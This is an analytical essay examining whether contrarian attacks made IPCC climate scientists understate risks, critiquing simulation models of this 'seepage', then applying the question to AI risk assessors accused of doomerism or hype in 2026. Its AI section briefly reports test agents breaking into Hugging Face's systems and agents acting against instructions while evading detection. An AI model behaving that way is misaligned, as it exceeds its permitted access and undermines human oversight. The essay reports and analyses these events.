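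The geologists' debate over an ancient extinction is the closest these studies come to a comparison without contrarians. It shows that scientists can resist a dramatic idea even when nobody is attacking them. But one debate cannot show how much of the IPCC's caution has the same origin, and explaining an ancient extinction is a different task from estimating a future danger.

There is also evidence of outside pressure. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's climate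 scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, thought industry's attacks on Benjamin Santer after the IPCC's second report had made later authors much more careful.

Shanklin and Harris were describing their beliefs about colleagues, which could be wrong, as could the scientists' accounts of their own caution. Brysse and colleagues accept that contrarians may have contributed but doubt that they were the main cause, because IPCC authors come from all over the world, while the attacks were for a long time concentrated in the United States. They add that pressure can make a scientist more defiant. When attacks do have an effect, they push in the same direction as scientists' own values, so readers can't tell from the finished report which was stronger.

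The timing of the errors is weak evidence for contrarian influence. The 1990 report projected too much warming and sea-level rise, whereas later reports tended to be accurate or too low. Scientists valued restraint as much in 1990 as they did afterwards, but organised opposition in the United States was still in its early stages. The evidence is weak because it depends on a single early report, and scientists in 1990 could not have foreseen the cooling caused by the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991. They also knew much more by the time they wrote the later reports.

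Governments are another possible cause, since their representatives approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and some of them want to weaken it. In the count by Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, where 1 is the weakest term, the summary's average confidence term scored 3.3 out of 5 and its average likelihood term 3.5 out of 6. Averages in the technical parts of the volume, which governments do not approve line by line, were between 3.1 and 3.5. Governments therefore do not seem to have made the summary's terms more cautious, but they could have removed whole sentences, which the count would miss. The summary is also supposed to contain the most important findings, and if those are the best supported, it should have scored higher than the chapters.

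The need to agree may matter more. Dozens of authors with different views have to settle on one text, and the easiest text to accept often leaves out the extremes. Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups err on the side of least drama more than individuals do. The 2007 sea-level range is consistent with this, since some individual scientists gave much higher estimates soon afterwards. But the need to agree should remove reassuring extremes as well as frightening ones, so it can't by itself explain why assessments would lean towards understatement. Either scientists' values or fear of contrarians could explain that.

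Herrando-Pérez and colleagues list seepage, the IPCC's guidelines and the complexity of the climate as causes of conservative language. They suggest that seepage is perhaps the main reason the IPCC errs on the side of least drama, but nothing in their count supports that ranking. None of the four studies compares scientists attacked by contrarians with similar scientists who were not, so none can show how much caution the attacks added.

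Researchers could separate some of the causes by asking each IPCC author for a private estimate before the group meets. The gap between the private estimates and the group's first draft would measure the effect of having to agree, and changes between the final draft and the approved summary would measure the effect of governments. The effect of contrarian pressure is harder to isolate, but contrarians attack some subjects far more than others, while the IPCC's guidelines and procedures are the same for all of them. Researchers could compare equally alarming findings on subjects that contrarians often attack and subjects they mostly ignore, and check years later how many of the findings labelled "likely" had proved true. If authors had understated their findings mainly on the attacked subjects, their training and the IPCC's procedures would be poor explanations.

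## A simulation of contrarian influence on scientists

The studies of the IPCC's caution lack a comparison group, a scientific community that contrarians left alone. A computer simulation can supply one, because researchers can run it with and without contrarians. Lewandowsky and colleagues published such a simulation in 2019, noting that the 2015 paper could offer only circumstantial evidence for seepage.

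The simulation is an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals, called agents, follow simple rules and influence one another. Social scientists developed the method in the 1970s and 1980s to study segregation and cooperation, and philosophers later adapted it to scientific communities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes.

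### How the agents learn

The model has 1,000 agents, some of them scientists and the rest contrarians. The agents start in 1950 believing there is only a 1% chance that the climate is changing. Every year until 2017, each agent takes in the latest global temperature, fits a straight line to the temperatures it remembers, and revises its belief according to the slope. Then, in each of five rounds of communication, every agent receives a slope that another agent has calculated and revises its belief again.

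Scientists and contrarians follow the same rules with different settings. To test for seepage, Lewandowsky and colleagues used these:

| Setting | Scientists | Contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| Years remembered | 15 | 3 |
| Skew | 0 | 0.015 |
| Temperature record | GISTEMP | HadCRUT4 |

The skew is a bias in interpretation. An agent subtracts it from every slope before treating the slope as evidence, so a skew of 0.015 takes 0.15°C a decade off any trend. The agent then turns the result into a likelihood ratio, a number for how strongly the evidence favours a hypothesis:

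likelihood ratio = 10^(slope − skew)

The slope is in °C a year. A ratio above 1 supports climate change, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives the new belief in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the temperature rises steadily by 0.018°C a year, close to the real rate since 1970. For a scientist, each slope has a likelihood ratio of 10^0.018, or about 1.04. The odds therefore grow by 4% with each revision and by 28% a year. A belief of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so the odds must grow 99-fold to become even, which takes about 18 years. The scientist's belief reaches 99% after about another 18 years.

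A contrarian who receives the same slopes subtracts 0.015 from each, which leaves 0.003. The odds then grow by only 4% a year and would take about 111 years to become even, longer than the 68 years the simulation covers.

### Results with and without contrarians

Lewandowsky and colleagues ran every version of the model 100 times. Without contrarians, the scientists were virtually certain of climate change by about 2000, whether they remembered 3, 10, 15 or 30 years. They agreed sooner when they used GISTEMP than when they used HadCRUT4, which has little Arctic data.

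This timing roughly matches the IPCC's reports. In 1990 the IPCC thought unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more, and in 2007 it called warming unequivocal. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe the match as only qualitative. It is weak support for the model because how quickly the agents change their beliefs depends on the unit of measurement. If the formula used °C per decade, every slope would be ten times larger, and the scientist in the example would reach even odds in under two years.

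A second experiment tested what makes an agent keep rejecting climate change. Agents who remembered only three years wavered more but still became convinced if they had no skew. Agents with the skew never accepted climate change, however many years they remembered. The example shows why. If the temperature had stayed flat from 1950 to 1970 and then risen by 0.018°C a year, a skewed agent's belief would have fallen from 1% to about 0.02% by 1970 and recovered only to about 0.1% by 2017.

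The third experiment tested for seepage by mixing contrarians with scientists. Contrarians made up 3%, 10% or 20% of the agents. They sent messages in proportion to their number, sent them at twice that rate, or made up half of all communicators. This gave nine settings, grouped here by contrarians' share of messages.

| Messages from contrarians | Settings | Scientists' agreement | Clear effect in the "pause" years |
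|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | Almost unaffected | No |
| 6% | 1 | Later | No |
| 10% | 1 | Later | No |
| 20% | 2 | Later | Yes |
| 40% | 1 | Later | Yes |
| 50% | 3 | Later | Yes |

Scientists eventually agreed in all nine settings. In eight, they agreed later than they would have without contrarians, and Lewandowsky and colleagues count this delay as seepage. The exception was the setting closest to the known make-up of climate science, where about 3% of researchers are contrarians. Lewandowsky and colleagues found only "limited support" for the hypothesis in the years after 1998, the period it was meant to explain, because the effect was clear only when contrarians sent at least a fifth of the messages.

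The count of eight out of nine also makes the result look broader than it is, because the nine settings contain only six different mixes of messages. What a simulated scientist learns from others depends on that mix, so a few contrarians who talk a lot can have the same effect as many who talk a little.

In a final experiment, Lewandowsky and colleagues added 1,000 members of the public, who saw no temperature data and heard only other agents' interpretations. Contrarians applied the skew before passing anything on to them. The public still came to agree with the scientists when contrarians made up 20% of the agents and sent a proportionate share of the messages. It remained unconvinced when contrarian and scientific messages were equally common. The simulated public accepted climate change much more slowly than real Americans, whose acceptance was already about as high 20 years earlier.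 Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest it may come from factors they left out, such as political attitudes and trust in sources.

### Why agreement comes late but still comes

The delay follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If contrarians' messages showed no warming on average and made up 3% of all messages, the scientist in the example would reach even odds about half a year late. The delay would be nearly four years at 20% and about 13 years at 50%.

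The same arithmetic explains why contrarians could not prevent agreement. Even if half of the messages came from contrarians, they would have to report an average cooling of about 0.25°C a decade to cancel what scientists learn from the data and from one another. They cannot do this in the model because the world is warming and they pass on the slopes they measured, without the skew.

The simulated contrarians also report every three-year trend, including the steepest, whereas real contrarians mention short trends only when they are low. The slope through three yearly temperatures is half the difference between the last and the first, so over several decades these slopes add up to roughly the total warming. A short memory makes the contrarians' messages erratic but not much lower in the long run. Some of the delay may therefore come from the other difference between the two groups, which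 is the temperature record they use. Lewandowsky and colleagues gave contrarians HadCRUT4 to accentuate the contrast, and their first experiment had shown that this record slows agreement even among unbiased scientists.

### Who scientists hear, and whether they believe it

The amount of seepage in the model depends on the contrarians' share of the messages, which nobody has measured. Lewandowsky and colleagues justify shares above 3% by pointing out that bloggers and think tanks also take part in the debate. They cite studies of the press, including one that found contrarians in 17% of media articles on climate change in 2011–12. But these studies measure what newspaper readers encounter, and climate scientists also get information from journals, conferences and colleagues. The researchers admit that outsiders' influence on scientists is difficult to quantify, and they take no position on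 which of the eight settings with amplified or more numerous contrarians is right. They nevertheless dismiss the 3% setting as too conservative, and on that basis consider it warranted to conclude that denial can affect scientists.

The model also assumes that scientists believe what contrarians tell them. A simulated scientist gives a three-year trend from a contrarian the same weight as a 15-year trend from a colleague. A real climate scientist who heard that warming had stopped because the last three years were cool would know that three years are too few to show this, and would probably recognize the speaker as a contrarian.

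These scientists should learn nothing even from their colleagues' messages, because they all use the same temperature record and remember the same 15 years, so they all calculate the same slope. The agents apply Bayes' rule correctly to each message, but they treat repetition as new evidence. An agent that recognized the repetition would ignore the five messages a year, and contrarians would then have no influence.

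*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption in its model, where agents learn only from one another's messages, and acknowledges that this departs from proper Bayesian learning because the messages contain no new evidence. Repetition may well sway people, so the assumption could be realistic. But it weakens Lewandowsky and colleagues' claim that an idealised, fair-minded community is vulnerable to seepage, because part of the vulnerability comes from a mistake that an ideal reasoner would not make.

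They also think their simulations probably give a lower bound on seepage, since real scientists have biases of their own. Some of the simplifications do make the simulations understate seepage, such as having contrarians report steep trends as readily as flat ones. But others, including the equal trust in contrarians and the repeated evidence, make them overstate it, so the result is not a lower bound.

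### Belief in warming is not the same as framing

Seepage concerns the language and assumptions that scientists adopt, but the model represents neither. Its scientists never start calling a period of slow warming a "pause", and their memory is fixed at 15 years, so they never look at a shorter period after hearing from contrarians. Only the strength of their belief that the climate is changing varies, and most of the climate scientists who wrote about a "hiatus" had no doubt that it was changing.

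The choice of 15 years is also awkward because the typical "pause" in the journals was 15 years long. Lewandowsky and colleagues say it represents the normal practice of ignoring short-term fluctuations, but it means that the simulated scientists, who are supposed to be beyond criticism, judge the climate by the same length of trend that the seepage paper blamed real scientists for taking too seriously.

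The model also could not reproduce the puzzle that real scientists wrote about, that the world had warmed less than they expected. Under its formula, a flat trend has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves belief unchanged, while even a weak upward trend strengthens it. An ordinary likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if it were false, so a flat trend would count somewhat against rapid warming. Belief builds up from year to year in the model, so a gap after 1998 may come entirely from slower learning in earlier decades.

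The agents do not fear being called alarmist, misjudge their colleagues' opinions or underestimate their own susceptibility, which are the three psychological weaknesses that the 2015 paper proposed. The model therefore reaches a similar outcome by a different mechanism and cannot support the original explanation. It does show that misleading messages can slow a community's agreement without anyone acting in bad faith, as Lewandowsky and colleagues emphasise. That makes seepage possible under certain assumptions, but whether it happened depends on whether those assumptions describe climate science.

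### Misleading policymakers without touching the scientists

Contrarians may be able to sway policymakers without influencing scientists. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's campaign to persuade policymakers that the harm from smoking was uncertain. In the model, scientists test whether a new treatment is better than an old one that works half the time. The new treatment is slightly better, but by chance some studies suggest it is worse. Policymakers start out sceptical of the new treatment. They learn about it from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the studies in which it did badly.

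The propagandist doesn't need to invent results. Suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment, which works 55% of the time, on ten patients. In about a quarter of these studies, it will work for fewer than five patients, which gives the propagandist around five genuine but misleading results to share in every round. In many of the simulations, the scientists became convinced of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

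Large studies protect policymakers because they rarely support the wrong conclusion. Listening to more scientists also protects them. Adding scientists does not generally help if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, because a larger community produces more misleading studies for the propagandist to choose from. A propagandist who pays for research does best by splitting the money among the smallest possible studies and publishing only the favourable ones.

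Weatherall and colleagues describe the contest between scientists and a propagandist as a tug of war. In each round, the scientists' evidence multiplies a policymaker's belief in the truth by a number above 1, on average, and the propagandist's evidence multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product is below 1, even a modest delay in ending the scientific debate would leave policymakers further from the truth, because the propagandist would have longer to work. The same delay can help the scientists by stopping them from settling too soon on the wrong answer.

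Journalists can unintentionally have a weaker form of the propagandist's effect. When a simulated journalist reported one study from each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported all the studies. In the 2019 model, too, the public did worst when both sides had an equal hearing.

Weatherall and colleagues also checked whether their result depended on repetition, since policymakers could receive the same study from both a scientist and the propagandist. When they removed the duplicates, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern was much the same. A similar check would be useful for the seepage model because its results depend more on repetition.

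They argue that their model shows more than a possibility, because historians have documents showing that the tobacco industry planned and carried out this strategy. The model explains how such a strategy could succeed. The seepage model has less historical support. Contrarians' campaigns are well documented, but there is no comparable record of climate scientists accepting contrarians' short trends as evidence. Seepage is also less necessary to explain public doubt, since the tobacco model shows how policymakers can be misled while scientists are unaffected.

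### Misleading influence inside science

Other models put the biased participants among the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues describe one by Holman and Bruner, in which an industry scientist draws on a biased source of data and shares the results with other scientists. Those scientists do better when they are highly connected to one another. They can also compare the industry scientist's results with everyone else's and ignore those that look too improbable, which the scientists in the 2019 model cannot do.

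Schöppl's *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the seepage model. It simulates 30 scientists who investigate one hypothesis by finding and sharing up to nine pieces of evidence. The scientists understand how the pieces are related, so they can tell what each one implies. Schöppl measures error by how far their beliefs are from what all nine pieces together would justify.

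In one version of the simulation, industry influenced a quarter of the scientists to work on the least informative questions. Error and disagreement rose after about ten rounds because uninformative findings displaced better ones. In the other version, the same share of scientists published only true but misleading findings. This roughly doubled the community's average error between rounds 10 and 50, even though about a fifth of the simulations had no misleading findings.

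In both versions the community tended to recover in the long run. Schöppl explains that there is a limited amount of evidence to find, so even industry's scientists help to uncover all of it. The simulated climate scientists also agreed in the end, and both designs make recovery likely. But Schöppl's simulated scientists do not mistake repetition for evidence, and misleading colleagues still slowed them down. This supports the general idea of a delay better than the seepage model does, although a quarter is a far larger share than the 3% of climate scientists who are contrarians.

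### Whether evidence protects a community

Lewandowsky and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a committed minority of 10% can reverse the majority's opinion, and experiments that put the threshold at around 25%. In their own simulation, however, scientists still came to agree on climate change when contrarians were 20% of the agents and sent half of the messages. The researchers think the temperature record probably protected the scientists because it gave them evidence that contrarians could not control.

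In the lobbying model by Giachini and colleagues, agents have no such evidence. They judge whether a harmful event will occur using only messages from one another and from paid lobbyists. One lobbyist with a large enough budget can persuade the whole network, and two equally matched opposing lobbyists can keep opinion swinging back and forth. The contrast with the simulated climate scientists supports the idea that independent evidence matters, though the two models differ in many other ways.

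*Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (2026) models agents who receive a constant signal pointing towards the facts but also imitate their neighbours. Imitation can make agents keep an error they would have corrected on their own. In the 2019 model, scientists add up evidence over decades, so a persistent warming trend eventually outweighs anything contrarians say. If real scientists partly copy their colleagues' framing, a misleading framing could last longer than that model implies.

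Poor communication can also prevent agreement even when there are no contrarians. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) finds that noise alone can keep fully Bayesian learners from reaching a consensus, even when they communicate a lot. Agents in the seepage model pass slopes to one another without error, so the model cannot show how much disagreement ordinary misunderstandings would have caused.

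A stubborn minority can also disrupt agreement without changing anyone's mind. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested this with groups of AI language models. When 10% of the agents refused to change their opinion, the groups' average opinion barely moved, but they reached consensus much less often. For one small model, the consensus rate fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. Language models are a poor stand-in for climate scientists, but the results illustrate that failing to agree and adopting a contrarian view are separate outcomes, so a study of seepage would have to measure both.

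### What a better model would need

Two recent lines of work could make the simulated scientists more realistic. In the 2019 model any agent can hear from any other, whereas real scientists belong to networks and trust some people more than others. *How the structure of scientific communities could impact the public uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, 2025) added both features to a model of scientists and citizens. When agents gave more weight to people who shared their beliefs, the public favoured the correct theory most often if scientists were moderately connected. Too little information reached people when scientists had few connections, and misleading results spread too easily when they had many. If climate scientists had the same preference for like-minded sources, they would find contrarians easier to ignore.

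The other line of work is closer to framing. *Industrial Distraction* (Freeborn and O'Connor, 2025) analyses how industry can mislead people with accurate and often high-quality research that changes their understanding of what causes what. The tobacco industry, for example, supported sound research on asbestos because another cause of lung cancer drew attention away from cigarettes. A true statement about a decade of slow warming could likewise change what scientists think needs explaining. A simulation in which the temperature slope only raises or lowers belief in climate change cannot represent this effect.

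In a model of seepage as the 2015 paper defined it, scientists would choose how many years to look at and how to describe a period of slow warming, and both choices could depend on what they hear. The model would also need contrarians who adapt. In *Below the Surface*, Sobkowicz (2026) says that damage to science differs from wear in a machine mainly because it involves a strategic adversary, and he calls for agent-based models that include one. He thinks the existing data are too fragmentary to show whether science is merely under strain or close to a tipping point.

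The most useful data for a model of seepage would show where climate scientists got their information about the slowdown. Researchers could ask a sample of them to log their reading and conversations about recent temperatures, and how much they trust each source. It is too late to collect such logs for the "pause", but citations, conference programmes and e-mails that scientists agree to share could give a rough estimate for those years. If contrarians supplied only a few percent of what scientists heard, the 2019 model would predict almost no seepage.

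## Accusations of doomerism and hype against AI assessors

AI assessors write official reports on what AI can do and how dangerous it may become, or run the tests behind those reports. They face accusations much like those that climate scientists faced. Some critics accuse them of doomerism, which means exaggerating the dangers of AI. Others accuse them of hype, which means exaggerating what AI can do, whether to sell it or to warn of it.

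Accusations of doomerism grew much louder in September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He said the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" by 2030. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that his posts had 173 million views within weeks. Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace the development of their most advanced models.

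### Officials and investors against "doomers"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "AI czar", had been making the accusation for over a year. In August 2025 he said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that no superintelligent AI had spiralled out of control (Fortune, 2025). This was a weak argument against anyone who expected such a system years later. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening governments into passing rules that would hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025). He was still saying so in August 2026, after leaving his post (Fortune, 2026).

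Trump joined in on 14 September 2026, calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put them in the same category as climate change. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had just suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Later that month a political adviser to Trump wrote a memo that circulated in the White House, blaming effective altruism for having "built the AI-doom pipeline". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible, and some of its donors fund research on AI risk. The adviser named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Critics call these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went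 from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

Other officials objected more to the proposed remedies than to the warnings. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained of alarmism without solutions. But Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, reports that he also wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their risks, and that the United States would propose a warning system with China for AI incidents. Proposing such a system implies that the risks are real, so the administration was divided over whether the warnings were a hoax.

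People in the industry made the accusation too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called the scaremongering irresponsible (Chen, 2026, in Chinese). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" whose resignation was part of an organised media campaign, though he granted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt (Goertzel, 2026, *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). If Coxon was worried before he joined the companies, his resignation is weaker evidence of what he saw there, but his fears could still be justified.

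Johnston, who sympathises with the AI safety movement, tried to find out who was behind the backlash. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included the claim that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and criticism of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. All nine spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry supports, though others had no known ties.

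The spike is good evidence that assessors came under sudden pressure, but the count is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign, because thousands of people reacting separately to the same viral post would also produce a spike. Johnston looked for accounts that attacked AI safety but did not run the same analysis on accounts that promoted it, even though those accounts had just had a very successful week.

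### Scholars on hype at the UN

The United Nations set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, another official assessment, so an attack on his judgment could affect both assessments. From the start, the panel had to avoid accusations of both doomerism and hype. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented it in February 2026, he asked for "less hype, less fear", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). That same month, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (Euronews, 2026). She was objecting to the UN's authority over AI, and the panel had not yet published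 anything.

In September the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which it treated as evidence that humans could lose control of AI agents. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, and two colleagues disputed this interpretation in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). They argue that the agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route, and they blame the company that set up these conditions. They also criticise the panel for reading the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed human-like motives, as when the panel said agents had "willingly" taken a risk for the good of the group. In their view, presenting the break-in as startling machine behaviour "serves to hype the models".

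Their point about the written reasoning is a real scientific objection, since the text a model produces may not show what caused its behaviour. Their main contrast is less convincing, because a company can be careless with a model that has also learned to pursue the wrong goals, and it should be liable in either case. The panel also addressed the carelessness. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the "immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity.

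The panel's first report, in July, had drawn similar criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compared its definition of AI with earlier official ones and found that each revision had made the people who design and build AI less visible. A security blogger made a more specific charge in flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. The report's claims about the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, cited two pages by Anthropic and a blog post by a partner in Anthropic's Glasswing project. The blogger called this "all Anthropic marketing". Anyone can check the charge against the report's references, and the panel could fix the problem by citing independent tests of the same model. If those tests confirmed the abilities, the panel would have been right about the danger despite its careless sourcing.

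Other critics objected to the panel's funding. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. An article in Tech Policy Press lists the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and criticizes the report for not giving the amounts. It also compares the panel with the IPCC, whose biggest problem with independence is government approval of its summaries. It is unclear whether governments can filter the AI panel's reports in the same way.

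### Charges against independent evaluators

METR became a target after Amodei proposed that outside evaluators such as METR should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, placed METR in "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". The foundation pointed out that METR's chief executive had argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government, but neither fact shows that METR has got a test result wrong.

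In a long post on X, the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) argued that METR and groups that publicise AI danger depend on funding from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He said that Anthropic stock worth over $7.7 billion makes up most of the foundation's portfolio, so Anthropic's growth means more money for an "AI Doom Machine". He concluded that METR "is on Anthropic's payroll". That is an exaggeration even if he has the finances right, because a foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from it. An indirect interest can still matter, though, and readers of METR's reports would want to know about it.

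A different critic, Gyges (2026), thought METR was too weak. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* argued that METR has too few staff, has no powers that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it would be checking. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges praised METR for its candour and did not accuse it of exaggerating.

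In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) combined the two accusations. He described predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims" and argued that most members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations including METR, grew with funding from effective altruists. He also found that people moved between evaluators, donors and AI companies. The head of one evaluator, for example, had worked for both OpenAI and a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Such a small field could easily develop shared blind spots, but overlapping careers do not show whether it overstates or understates AI's risks.

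### The effect to expect

Lewandowsky predicted that climate scientists who feared the label "alarmist" would play down the danger. By the same reasoning, an AI assessor who fears the label "doomer" would write less, or less firmly, about extinction and loss of control. An assessor who fears being accused of hype would add more caveats when describing what AI can do. Those caveats would weaken the warnings too, because AI can escape human control only if it is capable enough.

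Trump and Sacks consider AI powerful and mostly beneficial, while Tucker and colleagues think companies exaggerate its powers and avoid blame for the harm it does. But an assessor could placate both groups by saying less about what advanced AI might do, although scholars who object to hype would still want stronger statements about companies. If the UN panel gave less space to misaligned goals and more to liability, it would be adopting its critics' framing. That would count as seepage unless the critics had given the panel a good scientific reason for the change.

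The charge that an evaluator depends on Anthropic can push the evaluator in different directions. METR would have to be visibly tougher on Anthropic to satisfy Gyges, which might mean stating its findings more strongly, while satisfying Bass would require it to sound less alarmed about AI in general.

The climate account also assumes that scientists have a well-supported finding to retreat from. Contrarians, in the sense used here, reject such findings. Someone who denied that AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems would be a contrarian, but someone who thinks human extinction is very unlikely would not, because experts disagree on the odds and the UN panel found no reliable estimate of them. If an assessor tones down a sentence about extinction, there is no measurement to show which version was more accurate. Claims about capability are easier to judge, since later tests can show whether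 a model could do what the assessor said.

The source of the accusation probably also matters. A climate scientist can ignore a hostile blogger, but staff at a government institute have more to fear when the president calls the risk they study a hoax. If they chose safer words to keep their jobs, that would be deliberate hedging rather than seepage.

### Pressures to warn more loudly

Assessors are also accused of being too calm. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of argument, found six speakers who thought that complacency and denial were delaying safety work. They believed researchers and institutions were censoring themselves or ignoring the risks because the risks are unsettling. One speaker made the opposite charge, that talk of extinction comes from men who fear losing status to cleverer machines. These are accusations about other people's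 motives, so they show that both kinds of pressure exist but not that either is justified.

Sceptics of AI risk can suffer socially for their views. In Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the psychologist's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker published a long reply, Pinker (2026), *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on the difference between AI safety and AI doom. A well-known Harvard professor risks less in such a quarrel than a young evaluator whose friends and future employers all worry about extinction. In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant described feeling pressure from their own circle to accept an argument for a high risk outright instead of giving it some weight. This is only an anecdote, but it describes seepage in the opposite direction, with social pressure to rate the risk higher.

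Marketing is another possible source of exaggeration. At the Security Council in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said AI could be a risk to all humanity. A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power, and an assessor who relies on the company's own tests may repeat the advertisement. But warnings also have a commercial cost. Curi and Caputo note that the attacks on Amodei worried investors just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes it hard to believe that the warnings were purely a sales technique.

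Donors who fear extinction may prefer to fund people who share that fear. Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism, as any powerful interest does. But none of the critics who point to funding compares evaluators that have different funders. If METR and an evaluator without such donors tested the same model and reached similar conclusions, the source of METR's money would matter much less.

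Audiences may reward warnings as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked 89 people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

| Answers of the 89 attendees | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
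| Share who put the risk at 40% or more | 57% | 65% |

Academics and other attendees gave similar answers. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. They do show the kind of audience that experts on AI risk often address. A speaker who wanted applause from that audience would have little reason to understate the danger. However, the survey covered only the listeners, and nobody measured whether the speakers adjusted what they said.

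### How the accused responded

A week after Trump's posts, three members of the UN panel spoke at an event in New York. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people treat AI risk either as killer robots and the end of everything or as something that hardly matters. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*.

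This event may not be an example of seepage, even though assessors criticised alarm soon after politicians had attacked it. Barral was answering a journalist's question about Coxon and may always have held this view. Ressa criticised dismissal as much as alarm. Bengio's distinction is ordinary scientific practice, and he also asked for an open discussion of how severe the risks are.

On the same day, the panel said in a press release that the traditional way of safeguarding AI "is unravelling". It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. Two days later, Bengio told the Security Council that some AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the three main threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger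 governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Bengio had been just as direct when the panel's first report came out, saying in a United Nations statement that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. A CBS News interview with him has an even blunter headline, *We're racing towards huge dangers*. He is therefore a poor example of an assessor whom the accusations have made timid. He is also an unusual assessor, because a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has little to fear from being called a doomer.

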